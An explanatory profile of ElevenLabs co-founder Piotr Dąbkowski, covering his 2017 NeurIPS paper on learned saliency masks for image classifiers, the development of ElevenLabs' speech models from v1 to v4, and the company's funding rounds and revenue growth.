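# Piotr Dąbkowski: from machine learning at Google to co-founding ElevenLabs

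## What did Dąbkowski study and work on before ElevenLabs?

Piotr Dąbkowski (born December 1994) is a Polish engineer who co-founded the voice AI company ElevenLabs in 2022 with Mati Staniszewski, a friend from school. Staniszewski is the chief executive and does most of the talking in public, while Dąbkowski leads the research. Business profiles usually call Dąbkowski the chief technology officer, but ElevenLabs' Polish-language page *Piotr Dąbkowski* gives his title as "Co-Founder, Research".

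Dąbkowski builds trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted on many examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. ElevenLabs made its name with text-to-speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio, and voice cloning, which produces new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. Dąbkowski's best-documented earlier work concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or an audio clip, to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each.

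### School, university and jobs

Dąbkowski attended the Mikołaj Kopernik (Copernicus) High School in Warsaw, where he met Staniszewski. Forbes also describes them as high school friends in *AI's Inner Voice* (2025). According to the Polish public broadcaster Polskie Radio, Dąbkowski has a BA in engineering from Oxford and a master's degree (MPhil) in advanced computer science from Cambridge. He finished the master's in 2017.

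Dąbkowski's jobs are harder to confirm. The fullest list is in *Who is the CTO of ElevenLabs?* (2024), a profile by Clay, a company that sells business contact details. It lists him as an intern at Opera Software, the Norwegian browser maker, from July 2015 to June 2016, and as a software engineering intern at Google from July to September 2016. It then places him at Tessian, a London email security firm, from November 2017 to February 2018, and at Google from March 2018 until January 2022, when he left to start ElevenLabs.

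The months are uncertain. No employer statement has been found to confirm them, and Clay dates both degrees from January to January. English universities don't run their courses on that schedule, so those entries are probably accurate only to the year. The order is still consistent, with the Google internship in the summer before his Cambridge year and Tessian just after that year.

There is even less detail about his work at Google. ElevenLabs' English biography, *Piotr Dabkowski*, describes it as "machine learning". Polskie Radio calls him a former software engineer, and Clay's profile uses both descriptions. Both can be true, since many software engineers build machine learning systems. But none of these accounts names a team, product or publication from his nearly four years at the company, or connects his time there with speech.

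### The 2017 saliency paper

As part of his research at Cambridge, Dąbkowski wrote *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) with Yarin Gal, then a machine learning researcher at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute. The paper presented a fast way to find which part of a picture a classifier depends on. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

A classifier can be right for the wrong reason. If polar bears are the only class in a photo collection that appears with snow, a classifier can label every polar bear correctly by detecting only the snow, and its perfect score won't reveal this. One way to check is to collect photos of bears without snow and snow without bears, and test the classifier on them. Another is to make a saliency map, which shows which parts of an image the classifier relied on, and see whether it highlights the snow or the bear.

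Researchers in 2017 already had ways to make such maps. Some methods computed how strongly the class score responded to a tiny change in each pixel, which was quick but gave rough maps. Others repeatedly removed parts of the picture and tracked the score, which gave maps that were easy to read but required a long search for each one.

Dąbkowski and Gal used two definitions of what a map should mark. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the picture that still produces a confident answer on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part that must be removed to eliminate that confident answer. In their example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region shows little more than part of one seal's face with its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier gives "seal" a probability above 90%. The destroying region is far larger because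 it has to cover all the evidence for seals. They wanted a single mask that would work well under both definitions.

Either test requires editing the picture, and every edit adds something as well as removing something. Painting a region green, for example, may lead the classifier to detect grass, which raises the probability of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. The mask itself, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 laid over the pixels, can do worse damage. Dabkowski and Gal show one whose variations are almost invisible to a person but stop a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. A search for the destroying region can end at such a pattern without revealing where the cat is.

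Their remedy was to blend instead of blanking out. If X is the original picture, M the mask and A some alternative picture, the edited version is

E = X·M + A·(1 − M)

pixel by pixel. Where M is 1 the original stays, and where M is 0 the alternative takes its place. Half the time they used a heavily blurred copy of the original for A, and otherwise a random colour with noise on top. Blur alone would not have been enough, since a blurred seashore or mountain range still looks much like one. Drawing a new A each time also kept the masks from adapting to one kind of filler.

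The whole aim then fits into one quantity, which training makes as small as possible:

L = λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log K + λ₃·R^λ₄

Here K is the probability of the chosen class when only the marked region remains, R is its probability once that region has gone, and the λs are fixed weights. The four terms do the following:

- TV, the total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. It penalises speckle and so makes the invisible trick patterns harder to produce.
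- AV is the average value of the mask, in effect a charge for its size.
- −log K is the sufficiency requirement. It is near zero when the classifier still recognises the object from the marked region, and it grows without limit as K falls towards zero.
- The last term is the destroying requirement. Its exponent, 0.3 in the main experiments, keeps up the pressure when R is already low. With λ₃ at 5, pushing R from 0.10 down to 0.01 lowers this term by about 1.25; without the exponent the gain would be 0.45.

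The published weights for the first two terms, 10 for smoothness and 0.001 for size, are odd. Since AV never exceeds 1, the size penalty would be at most 0.001, and a mask over the entire picture would score almost perfectly. The masks in the paper are nothing like that, so perhaps the two values were swapped in print.

One can minimise L from scratch for each picture. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi did something close to this in parallel work the same year, looking only for the destroying region. Dabkowski and Gal objected that such a search normally takes more than 100 steps per picture and that it overfits, so the mask reflects quirks of the one picture more than the classifier's general behaviour.

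So they trained a second network to produce the masks. It takes a picture and the name of a class and returns a mask in one pass, and once trained it no longer needs access to the classifier. The network is a U-Net, which first reduces an image to coarse features and then builds it back up to fine detail. The first half, the encoder, is a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they kept it fixed. At the coarsest level, a filter compares each location with a learned list of numbers that represents the requested class and damps the locations that do not match. The later layers sharpen the outline. They trained one masking network for each of three classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50), each on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. The masking network could process more than a hundred pictures a second on a standard graphics card.

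When every request named an object in the picture, training failed because the network learned to ignore the request and mask the dominant object, which was nearly always correct. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a fake label in 30% of training cases and counted only the size term for those. The network could then lower its loss only by returning an empty mask, so it had to use the class name. In their sample pictures, a request for "street sign" in a scene without one returns an empty mask, as intended. For "ski", the masks cover more than the skis, which Dabkowski and Gal took as a sign that the classifier needs supporting evidence from the surroundings. This is about as close as the paper comes to showing a real case of the snow problem.

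### How well it worked

To score maps, Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a metric of their own. Draw the tightest rectangle around the marked region, crop the picture to it, stretch the crop to the size that the classifier accepts, and read off the probability p of the requested class. If a is the crop's share of the image, then

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

with natural logarithms, and lower is better. A crop of 25% of the image that the classifier recognises with probability 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22, or about −1.16. The whole image at the same probability scores 0.22, because log 1 is zero. The floor of 0.05 keeps very small crops from producing wild values. Cropping also sidesteps the trick patterns, as no mask remains in the picture that the classifier sees.

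The other test, localisation, checked whether a box around the marked region matched the box a person had drawn around the object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn one was more than half of the total area the two covered. The results below are for ImageNet, with GoogLeNet as the classifier.

| Method | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
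| Masking network | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Feedback networks (best rival) | 38.7% | – |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient maps | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Iterative masks (Fong and Vedaldi) | 43.1% | – |
| Centred box, half the image area | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

The lead over the best rival is a modest 1.8 points. The lead over the iterative masks is larger and more meaningful, because that method had a similar aim but used a much slower search. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the error was 36.7%, close to the 34.3% of an earlier system trained on hand-drawn boxes. The test has limits, since ImageNet objects tend to be large and central, and a plain rectangle in the middle of the picture beats two of the published methods in the full comparison.

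The masking network also received the true label of every test picture, so it didn't have to identify the object itself. Its encoder had already been trained to recognise ImageNet objects, so the masks may show which parts of a picture matter to the encoder rather than to the classifier. To address this second concern, Dabkowski and Gal used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and replaced ResNet-50 with a small encoder trained from scratch. The masks still picked out recognisable objects, which shows that the method can work without a pretrained encoder. But they presented only sample pictures from this test, without error rates, so it is unclear how much the pretrained encoder contributed to the 36.9%.

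The polar bear example shows a more basic problem with the localisation test. If a classifier depends on snow, an accurate map should mark the snow, but the test would count that as an error. A low error rate therefore shows that the network can find objects, but it is weaker evidence that its maps show what the classifier used. The saliency metric is better because it uses the classifier's output, but the −log K term trains the network on nearly the same quantity, so a good score is partly to be expected.

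### What later researchers made of it

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested which parts of mask-producing networks mattered. They found that combining the two training aims worked better than using either alone. On a held-out part of ImageNet, with the classifier fixed, the localisation error was 39.8% when training for sufficiency alone, 41.2% when training only to lower the class probability after the salient region was removed, and 38.0% when training for both. The combined error fell to 35.7% when the second aim was changed to making the classifier as uncertain as possible after removal, instead of lowering one probability.

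Phang and colleagues also withheld the true label, because people who want an explanation often do not have it. Their best network had an error of 35.8% on the official validation pictures, against 36.9% for Dabkowski and Gal, but its task was somewhat different. It was trained against a changing pool of classifiers, so it marked whatever any classifier might use, and Phang and colleagues warn that this may be inadequate for explaining a specific one. Their network for a single fixed classifier had an error of 39.7%. Both kinds of network passed a basic check, in that accuracy fell sharply when the researchers deleted the marked pixels and trained new classifiers on what was left. Ten training examples per class were enough to come within 2.7 points of the best result.

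*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection that better localisation does not answer. A classifier learns from whole photographs, but the 2017 method judges masks by how the classifier responds to photographs that are part blur or part coloured noise. It is unclear what the classifier's probabilities mean on pictures so unlike its training data. Dąbkowski's method varies the filler at random, which makes any one artefact less useful but does not remove the mismatch with the training data.

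Jethani and colleagues also describe a more serious problem in some later systems, which train the mask-producing network and the classifier together. The mask can then encode the answer itself. One such system, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel, because the pixel's position had come to represent the digit. Dabkowski and Gal kept the classifier fixed, so it could not learn such a code.

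By 2026 the method was established in the literature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of ways to divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that it gives near-instant results but adds a second model that itself needs checking. Dabkowski and Gal had acknowledged this problem when they proposed the method, writing that their model "might have biases of its own" and that these would be worth studying.

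Researchers have nonetheless kept building learned explainers. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the best maps from several existing methods and reported the highest overall faithfulness across ten metrics on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. Most such metrics measure how much the prediction changes when the inputs that an explanation ranks as important are removed. But the researchers had used the same ten metrics to select the training examples, so the result is good evidence that a network can learn to do well on those metrics, but weaker evidence that the metrics measure faithfulness.

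Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, attached a small network to a frozen classifier and trained it to keep the prediction correct on the masked picture while concentrating the mask. This is essentially the sufficiency half of the 2017 aim, though they do not cite it. On CIFAR-10, their maps score better than those of Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, when pixels are added to a blank picture in order of importance (0.739 against 0.637, higher being better), but worse when pixels are removed from a full picture in that order (0.581 against 0.384, lower being better). Dąbkowski proposed a measure of a good explanation in 2017, but Singh and colleagues note that the field still has not agreed on one.

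In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) credit Dabkowski and Gal with the idea of doing the heavy computation once, in training, but return to optimising a new mask for every image. With only the top 10% of pixels kept, one classifier still gave the target class an average probability of 74.2%, against 56.4% for the best competing method. The method is slow, taking about 49 seconds per image in the main benchmark and 4.9 seconds in a shortened version that still beat every competitor on that kind of test. None of those competitors was a learned mask network, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy such a network gives up to produce a hundred masks a second.

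## How did ElevenLabs begin, and what has Dąbkowski built there?

ElevenLabs grew out of weekend projects that Dąbkowski and Staniszewski built together to try out new technology while Dąbkowski was at Google and Staniszewski was at Palantir, an American data analysis company. Staniszewski described three of these projects in a 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*. One was a recommendation model that showed a user a few items, then offered a new set closer to the one the user picked. Another was meant to measure the risk of cryptocurrencies but, he admitted, never fully worked. In early 2021 they made a speaking coach, which analysed how a person talked and suggested improvements.

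From the coach, they learned what speech software could already do, including recognising words, identifying who was speaking and generating a voice. The idea for a company came late that year. Staniszewski says in the interview that Dąbkowski was about to watch a film with his girlfriend, who didn't speak English, so they put it on in Polish. Foreign films in Poland often have a *lektor*, a single narrator who reads every part, male and female, in the same flat voice. Both founders had grown up with this and disliked it. They thought speech models could let people hear a film in their own language while keeping the actors' voices and delivery. Forbes reports that they saw the speaking coach as a way to start working on the problem.

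According to Clay's profile, Dąbkowski left Google in January 2022, and Forbes reports that both founders had left their jobs by May 2022. The two dates are compatible, because "by May" only sets a latest date. Dąbkowski may have left first, with Staniszewski following some months later. Jennifer Li, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in the company, remembers it as two people in London when she first met them. In *Where you build is who you are*, Li (2025) places that meeting about three years earlier, which also fits a start in 2022.

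### How the speech models work

Two people could compete in speech partly because so few others were working on it. Staniszewski told Sequoia that most researchers had gone into language models and some into images, where results are easier to see. He estimated that there were perhaps 50 to 100 outstanding people in audio. Two techniques that had transformed the other fields had also not yet been applied efficiently to speech. One was the transformer, a network that weighs how much each part of a sequence matters to the others. The other was diffusion, in which a model starts from noise and removes it step by step to leave a picture or sound. Audio models are also smaller than language models, so a company with good ideas and good data could do without the largest computers.

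In 2022, with the company already under way, the founders came across Tortoise, an open-source model that could copy a voice and generate speech with it. Staniszewski found the results incredible but unstable. He describes Tortoise as a source of ideas and a sign that the goal was possible, and says they then worked from scratch. Sequoia Capital's show notes for the episode call Tortoise "a starting point for ElevenLabs", which could suggest, contrary to his account, that the company built on its code.

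The work started with data. A language model can learn from text with little preparation, but good recordings are scarcer than text and often lack an accurate transcript. Almost none come with a description of how the speaker said the words. ElevenLabs therefore built its own speech-to-text system and hired people to label what a transcript leaves out, such as emotion and non-verbal sounds. Voice coaches trained these labellers and reviewed their labels.

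The next step was to predict sounds, much as a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The right sounds depend on the text that came before and sometimes on the text that comes after. Staniszewski's example is the line "What a wonderful day," which calls for a cheerful reading on its own. If the book continues "I said sarcastically", the line needs a different tone and the stress in a different place. A model that used only the earlier text would read the line wrongly because the clue comes after it.

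ElevenLabs needed a separate solution for voices. It trained a model to convert a recording into a compact code and then convert the code back into speech. The company let training determine which characteristics the code should hold, instead of giving the model a fixed list of features to match, such as sex and age. In principle, such a code can keep qualities that nobody thought to list.

The finished system produces speech from text and a voice code. The text determines the words and, through its context, much of the emotion. The voice code determines who seems to be speaking and whether that person's delivery tends to be calm or lively.

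This approach did not solve every problem. Customers wanted a slider to control the speed of a voice, but the team wanted the model to choose the right speed. Staniszewski told Li that the team spent nine months trying, failed, and added the slider. The company's rule since then has been to look for a fix in the product when research would take more than three months.

Nobody outside the company can check much of this. The 2017 saliency paper gave its formula, network and training set, so other researchers could rebuild the method and find its weaknesses. ElevenLabs has not published a similar account of its speech models or disclosed their architecture, size or training recordings. Outsiders therefore also cannot tell which of the ideas were Dąbkowski's. Staniszewski, who calls him a genius, credits him with some of the field's first innovations and with assembling the research team, which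 had about 15 researchers and research engineers at the time of the interview.

### From Eleven v1 to v4

ElevenLabs tested its first model with a small group in late 2022 and released it to the public in early 2023. The test version's text box held about as much text as a tweet. According to Staniszewski, one author put an entire book through it and uploaded the recording to a platform at a time when most banned AI narration. The platform took the narrator for a human, and the audiobook got good reviews. This is a company anecdote about one book, but it suggests that the first model could already pass as human in straightforward narration.

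ElevenLabs released Multilingual v2, a second-generation model that supported more languages, in August 2023. Another second-generation model, Turbo v2, was faster. *Turbo v2 数字の発音*, an ElevenLabs post on how the model pronounces numbers, puts its delay at about 400 milliseconds plus network time, roughly half that of v1.

ElevenLabs first released Eleven v3 as an alpha (an early test version) in 2025. The company changed the architecture and gave users more control over the performance. Users could write cues such as "whispers" or "sighs" in square brackets, and the model would act on them mid-sentence. Digital Terminal's *ElevenLabs Unveils Eleven v3 (Alpha) Text to Speech Model* reports that the model supported more than 70 languages, up from 33, but that the alpha needed more careful prompting than earlier models. According to The Decoder, the model's dialogue mode could handle any number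 of speakers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, offers an outside measure of this progress. Its listeners hear two clips of the same text without knowing which models made them, and choose one. The votes produce an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of votes for it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

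The ratings below come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* as it stood in August 2026, with 92 models on it.

| Model | Released | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual v2 | August 2023 | 1,097 | 29 |
| Turbo v2.5 | July 2024 | 1,098 | 28 |
| Flash v2.5 | December 2024 | 1,081 | 35 |
| Eleven v3 | February 2026 | 1,173 | 10 |
| Simba 3.2 (the leader) | July 2026 | 1,229 | 1 |

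By the formula, listeners would prefer v3 to Multilingual v2 about 61% of the time, so the new architecture was a real improvement. But they would prefer Simba 3.2 to v3 about 58% of the time. Six months after v3's full release, ElevenLabs no longer had the best-rated model on this board, and v3 cost ten times as much per character as the leader.

XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human* reports that Staniszewski previewed the successor at a summit in Warsaw. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced its launch on 28 September 2026 in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, one of the few public statements about the models that Dąbkowski has signed. They present two versions, Eleven v4 and the faster v4 Turbo, built on "an entirely new architecture" that they do not describe, and mention a new method for capturing a speaker's identity. A voice recorded in one language can now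 speak another with a native accent, whereas earlier models tended to drift back towards the original accent.

Both versions support more than 90 languages. Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026) reports that v4 can clone a voice from 10 seconds of audio. Two years earlier, TIME had reported that cloning required a few minutes of audio.

In the announcement, ElevenLabs' main quality figure for its own v4 model is that about 75% of listeners preferred it in blind comparisons with competing models, with results between 65% and 81% depending on the rival. A 75% preference is very large, equal to a gap of about 190 Elo points, more than three times Simba's lead over v3 in August. The choice of rivals and test lines probably matters a good deal, since a model built for emotion will do best on lines that call for it.

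Staniszewski and Dąbkowski also write that Artificial Analysis ranked v4 first, which is better evidence because the ranking comes from outside ElevenLabs. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* states that the company takes no payment for favourable results and that most of its published ratings come from a paid, screened panel. But it runs two rankings, the Provider Voice Arena, which uses each company's own voices, and the Controlled Voice Arena, in which every model clones the same reference recordings so that a pleasant stock voice gives no advantage. Around the time of v4's launch, 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* reported that an Alibaba model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, led the Controlled Voice Arena, so a first place can depend on which ranking is used and when.

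In its announcement, ElevenLabs reports a median of about 150 milliseconds from request to first speech for v4 Turbo, compared with 262 to 814 milliseconds for the rivals in its chart. This is again the company's own figure. The model accounts for about 100 of the 150 milliseconds. The 150-millisecond figure is more useful to customers because a clip can arrive quickly and still begin with silence. For this reason, Artificial Analysis counts that silence as part of the delay in its tests.

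Even 150 milliseconds is only part of the wait when someone talks to a voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation and can carry out tasks during it. In the design ElevenLabs used in 2025, one model turned the caller's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and the text-to-speech model started only after that. Staniszewski said the company was also developing a single model trained to do all three, which he expected to be quicker and more expressive but less reliable.

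ElevenLabs has since moved towards letting customers adapt the models. Murphy (2026) reports in *Building the interaction layer for AI* that Staniszewski promised in November that the company would help businesses fine-tune its voice models, which means training them further on a business's own data. Murphy also describes a preview of Interaction Engine, a system that controls when an agent should speak and stop.

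### Dąbkowski's role and the claim that he was first

In the author note to Dąbkowski's *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)*, ElevenLabs again calls him "Co-Founder, Research", a narrower title than the "chief technology officer" used in the press. The narrower title fits how Staniszewski describes him. ElevenLabs also credits him with being the first researcher to get past "the threshold of human-like AI speech", which is much harder to support because the company does not define the threshold or name a test that he passed.

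By at least one reasonable definition, others did this earlier. Microsoft's *Azure AI milestone* reports results from the Blizzard Challenge 2021, a competition in which listeners judge speech systems built from the same recordings. Listeners' judgments showed no significant difference between Microsoft's synthetic voice and natural speech, a year before the founders left their jobs. The result covers only a voice built from one shared dataset, and finding no significant difference does not prove that the two are the same. Still, it comes from a named test, and ElevenLabs offers none for its claim. Staniszewski also praised Tortoise, another developer's model that copied voices impressively before ElevenLabs had released anything, which further weakens the claim to be first.

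Forbes found that the company's early voices were far better than those of Siri and Alexa, and could convey happiness, excitement and laughter. Dąbkowski may well have led the first team to release a product that let anyone generate expressive speech of that quality in a voice of their choice.

### Has the model reached his "quality ceiling"?

In TIME's 2024 profile of him, Dąbkowski predicted that the model would soon hit a "quality ceiling", which the magazine explained as the point where the AI is indistinguishable from any human it mimics. TIME disclosed that it had a technology agreement with ElevenLabs.

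Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on the second task, so the clones were close to passing as human. The 80% is harder to interpret, because two real recordings of the same person can also sound like different people.

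*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also from 2025, bears more directly on Dąbkowski's work because some of its voices came from ElevenLabs. The researchers compared recordings of real people with clones and with invented voices from the company's Voice Design tool. They were testing for hyperrealism, where people judge an artificial voice to be more human than a real one, as has happened with AI-generated faces. The clones sounded realistic, but not more human than the real voices. This does not contradict the prediction, which only requires a clone to match the original.

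The 2026 studies differ somewhat on how convincing AI voices are. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners could not tell AI voices from real ones. Brief training changed how their brains responded to the two but did not improve their answers. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 1,768 participants judged speech from 138 systems and recognised 71.2% of the fakes, only slightly below the 72.9% in a 2021 study. They got better with practice.

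Although that figure remained stable, accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1% over the same period, as listeners mistook more of them for fakes. The average of the two accuracies dropped from 72.8% to about 67.7%, so listeners had become worse at telling real speech from artificial speech, though they were still well above chance. An average over 138 systems is also a poor guide to the best of them, which may fool listeners who catch weaker ones.

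For short clips, Dąbkowski was close to right within about a year, at least on whether a voice passes as human. The evidence that a clone passes as a specific person is weaker. All of these studies appeared before v4, and the figures in its launch announcement are hard to reconcile with the idea of a ceiling. If the leading systems had all become indistinguishable from people, listeners would have little reason to prefer one of them 75% of the time. They evidently still hear differences in how well a model performs a line, even when they might struggle to tell whether a human spoke it.

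Conversation is harder still, because an agent must also respond to what it hears and time its replies. In 2025 Staniszewski hoped ElevenLabs would show by early 2026 that most people could talk to an agent and take it for a human. His 2026 appearance on Cheeky Pint, *The world of voice AI, with Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs*, covered why AI still struggled with conversational speech.

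## How did ElevenLabs grow from a $9 million to a $22 billion valuation?

In 2022, investors put $2 million into ElevenLabs at a valuation of $9 million. In September 2026, investors bought shares at a valuation of $22 billion, about 2,400 times as much. The valuation grew fastest before the company had much revenue. By January 2024 it had risen more than 120-fold, based on the speech models and what investors hoped to earn from them. Since September 2025 it has risen at nearly the same rate as sales.

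A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In the September 2026 deal, investors bought $300 million of shares, about 1.4% of the company. The $22 billion valuation comes from assuming that the other 98.6% is worth the same per share.

ElevenLabs' shares have been offered in two kinds of deal. In a funding round, the company raises money by selling new shares. In a tender offer, employees and other shareholders sell shares they already own in one organised sale and keep the proceeds. Private companies use tender offers because their staff can't sell shares on a stock exchange.

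### The deals

| Announced | Type of deal | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 (raised in 2022) | Funding round (pre-seed) | $2 million | $9 million | Credo Ventures |
| June 2023 | Funding round (Series A) | $19 million | About $99 million | Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andreessen Horowitz |
| January 2024 | Funding round (Series B) | $80 million | $1.1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross |
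| January 2025 | Funding round (Series C) | $180 million | $3.3 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, ICONIQ Growth |
| September 2025 | Tender offer | $100 million | $6.6 billion | Sequoia Capital, ICONIQ |
| February 2026 | Funding round (Series D) | $500 million, later over $550 million | $11 billion | Sequoia Capital |
| May 2026 | Tender offer | $100 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Tender offer | $300 million | $22 billion | Wellington, T. Rowe Price |

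Most of these figures come from ElevenLabs' own announcements, starting with its January 2023 statement on the first round, but the valuations for 2023 and 2024 come from the press. For the Series A, Slator's *ElevenLabs raises $19M* (2023) gives $99 million, citing TechCrunch, while Fortune (2024) gives $100 million from the PitchBook database. *Voice AI startup ElevenLabs lands $80m from a16z and Sequoia* (Wanat, 2024) reports $1.1 billion for the Series B. Fortune names only Andreessen Horowitz as that round's lead investor, but the company's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2024), also lists Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Gross, a start-up investor.

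Sources disagree more about the valuation in the January 2025 round. XYZ's *ElevenLabs* cites a Polish venture capital report that puts it at 24.8 billion zloty. At the exchange rate used elsewhere in the article, that is about $6.9 billion, more than twice the $3.3 billion ElevenLabs announced that month. The report's figure may instead be from the tender offer eight months later.

The $9 million figure, from ElevenLabs' September 2026 announcement, is also odd because it is the only valuation in the table that isn't a multiple of 11. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company likes to set its valuations in such multiples. The figure would fit the pattern if it excluded the $2 million investment, since adding that would make $11 million.

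The five funding rounds add up as follows, in millions of dollars:

2 + 19 + 80 + 180 + 500 = 781

ElevenLabs' February 2026 announcement gives the same total. In May, further investors took the Series D above $550 million, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs adds BlackRock, Nvidia and Jamie Foxx to $550M+ Series D* (2026). That brings the total to more than $831 million.

The tender offers come to another $500 million, none of which was new capital for the company. ElevenLabs' May 2026 announcement mentions that month's tender offer only in the last paragraph. The offer closed alongside the Series D, so the shares were probably priced close to the $11 billion valuation.

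ElevenLabs calls the September 2026 deal an employee tender offer, but Dina (2026) reports in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* that existing investors also sold shares. Neither account shows whether Dąbkowski sold any. Staniszewski said the sale would help the company compete with larger AI companies to hire and keep researchers, which matters most to the team Dąbkowski leads.

The deal is also better evidence of the company's worth than the tender offer a year earlier. Sequoia and ICONIQ led the tender offer and already owned shares, so a higher price also raised the value of their existing shares. The 2026 deal included six new investors, among them Goldman Sachs and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC.

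### Revenue and valuation

ElevenLabs reports its sales as annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and contract income expressed as a yearly rate. For example, a customer who pays $100 a month adds $1,200. In a fast-growing company, this figure is higher than income over the past twelve months, and it does not measure profit.

In ElevenLabs' *Announcing an Employee Tender Offer at $6.6B valuation*, from September 2025, Staniszewski put annual recurring revenue at over $200 million. A year later it was $600 million. Dividing valuation by revenue gives

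September 2025: 6,600 / 200 = 33

September 2026: 22,000 / 600 ≈ 37

The first ratio is slightly too high because revenue was somewhere above $200 million. Still, the valuation rose 3.3-fold over the year while revenue tripled, so investors were paying only a little more for each dollar of sales. The ratio was similar in the February 2026 round, at about 33 times the revenue ElevenLabs reported for the end of 2025.

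This explanation doesn't fit the earlier increases. In *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*, Dina (2026) reports that Staniszewski has said ElevenLabs took about 20 months from the release of its first model in early 2023 to reach $100 million. It therefore got there in the autumn of 2024, well after its valuation had reached $1.1 billion.

By Staniszewski's account, the next $100 million took about ten months and the one after that took five. This looks like acceleration, but most of it is what steady percentage growth produces. If revenue doubles every ten months, going from $200 million to $300 million takes

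10 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 5.8 months

Revenue has since continued to grow quickly. In February, ElevenLabs said its revenue at the end of 2025 was over $330 million, and in May it gave the figure as $350 million. Revenue passed $500 million in the first four months of 2026. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, puts it at $700 million in November, which would mean it had doubled again in about eleven months. The $700 million figure comes from one unnamed person, and ElevenLabs declined to comment.

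These figures leave out costs. A voice agent needs a language model to write its replies, and ElevenLabs pays other AI companies for some of the models it uses. Part of what customers spend on agents therefore goes to suppliers that may also be competitors. The announcements don't include a profit figure, which would show how much is left after costs.

According to the same Bloomberg report, ElevenLabs is in early talks about a funding round at a $33 billion valuation, planned for the first quarter of 2027. At $700 million in revenue, the valuation would be 47 times revenue. More than half of the increase would come from investors paying more per dollar of revenue, which was not the case for the previous year's increase.

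Stanciuc calls the price steep compared with the company's peers. It is steep compared with Synthesia, a London AI video company valued at about 29 times its revenue in January. The comparison with the French AI company Mistral is less clear. Mistral's revenue passed $400 million early in the year, and its September valuation of €21 billion was more than 50 times that figure, but its revenue had probably grown by then.

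### From audiobooks to phone calls

The first customers mostly produced audio. In June 2023, ElevenLabs (2023) reported more than a million registered users after five months, among them authors producing audiobooks and game developers voicing characters. Its business partners included the audiobook company Storytel and the game studio Paradox Interactive.

The company launched its tool for building voice agents in late 2024, and developers used it to make more than 250,000 agents within two months. The total passed two million by September 2025 and reached ten million a year later. Many of these may be experiments that nobody calls, so the number of conversations is a better measure of use. ElevenLabs reported more than 15 million conversations a week in September 2026, three times as many as in February. Annual recurring revenue from its agents product had also more than tripled.

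Businesses use the agents for routine calls, such as refunds, insurance renewals, changes to phone plans and medical appointments. Customers include Deutsche Telekom, Stripe, the British insurer Admiral and the governments of Ukraine and Greece. This work appeals to ElevenLabs because a company with a support line gets calls every day, while an author needs a book narrated only once. The speech models from Dąbkowski's team matter here too, because callers notice a flat voice or a slow reply.

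In a September 2026 statement about its new finance chief, ElevenLabs (2026) put the share of revenue from large organisations at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier. Applied to annual recurring revenue, those shares give a rough picture of where the growth came from:

| | September 2025 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | $80 million | $330 million | $250 million |
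| Everyone else | $120 million | $270 million | $150 million |
| Total | $200 million | $600 million | $400 million |

Large organisations account for about 60% of the increase. This assumes they started at 40% of sales, which is uncertain because Staniszewski wrote in September 2025 that the split was "rapidly approaching" 50/50. Starting from 50% would lower their share of the growth only to about 58%. Sales to everyone else more than doubled, so the company added business customers without losing its original market.

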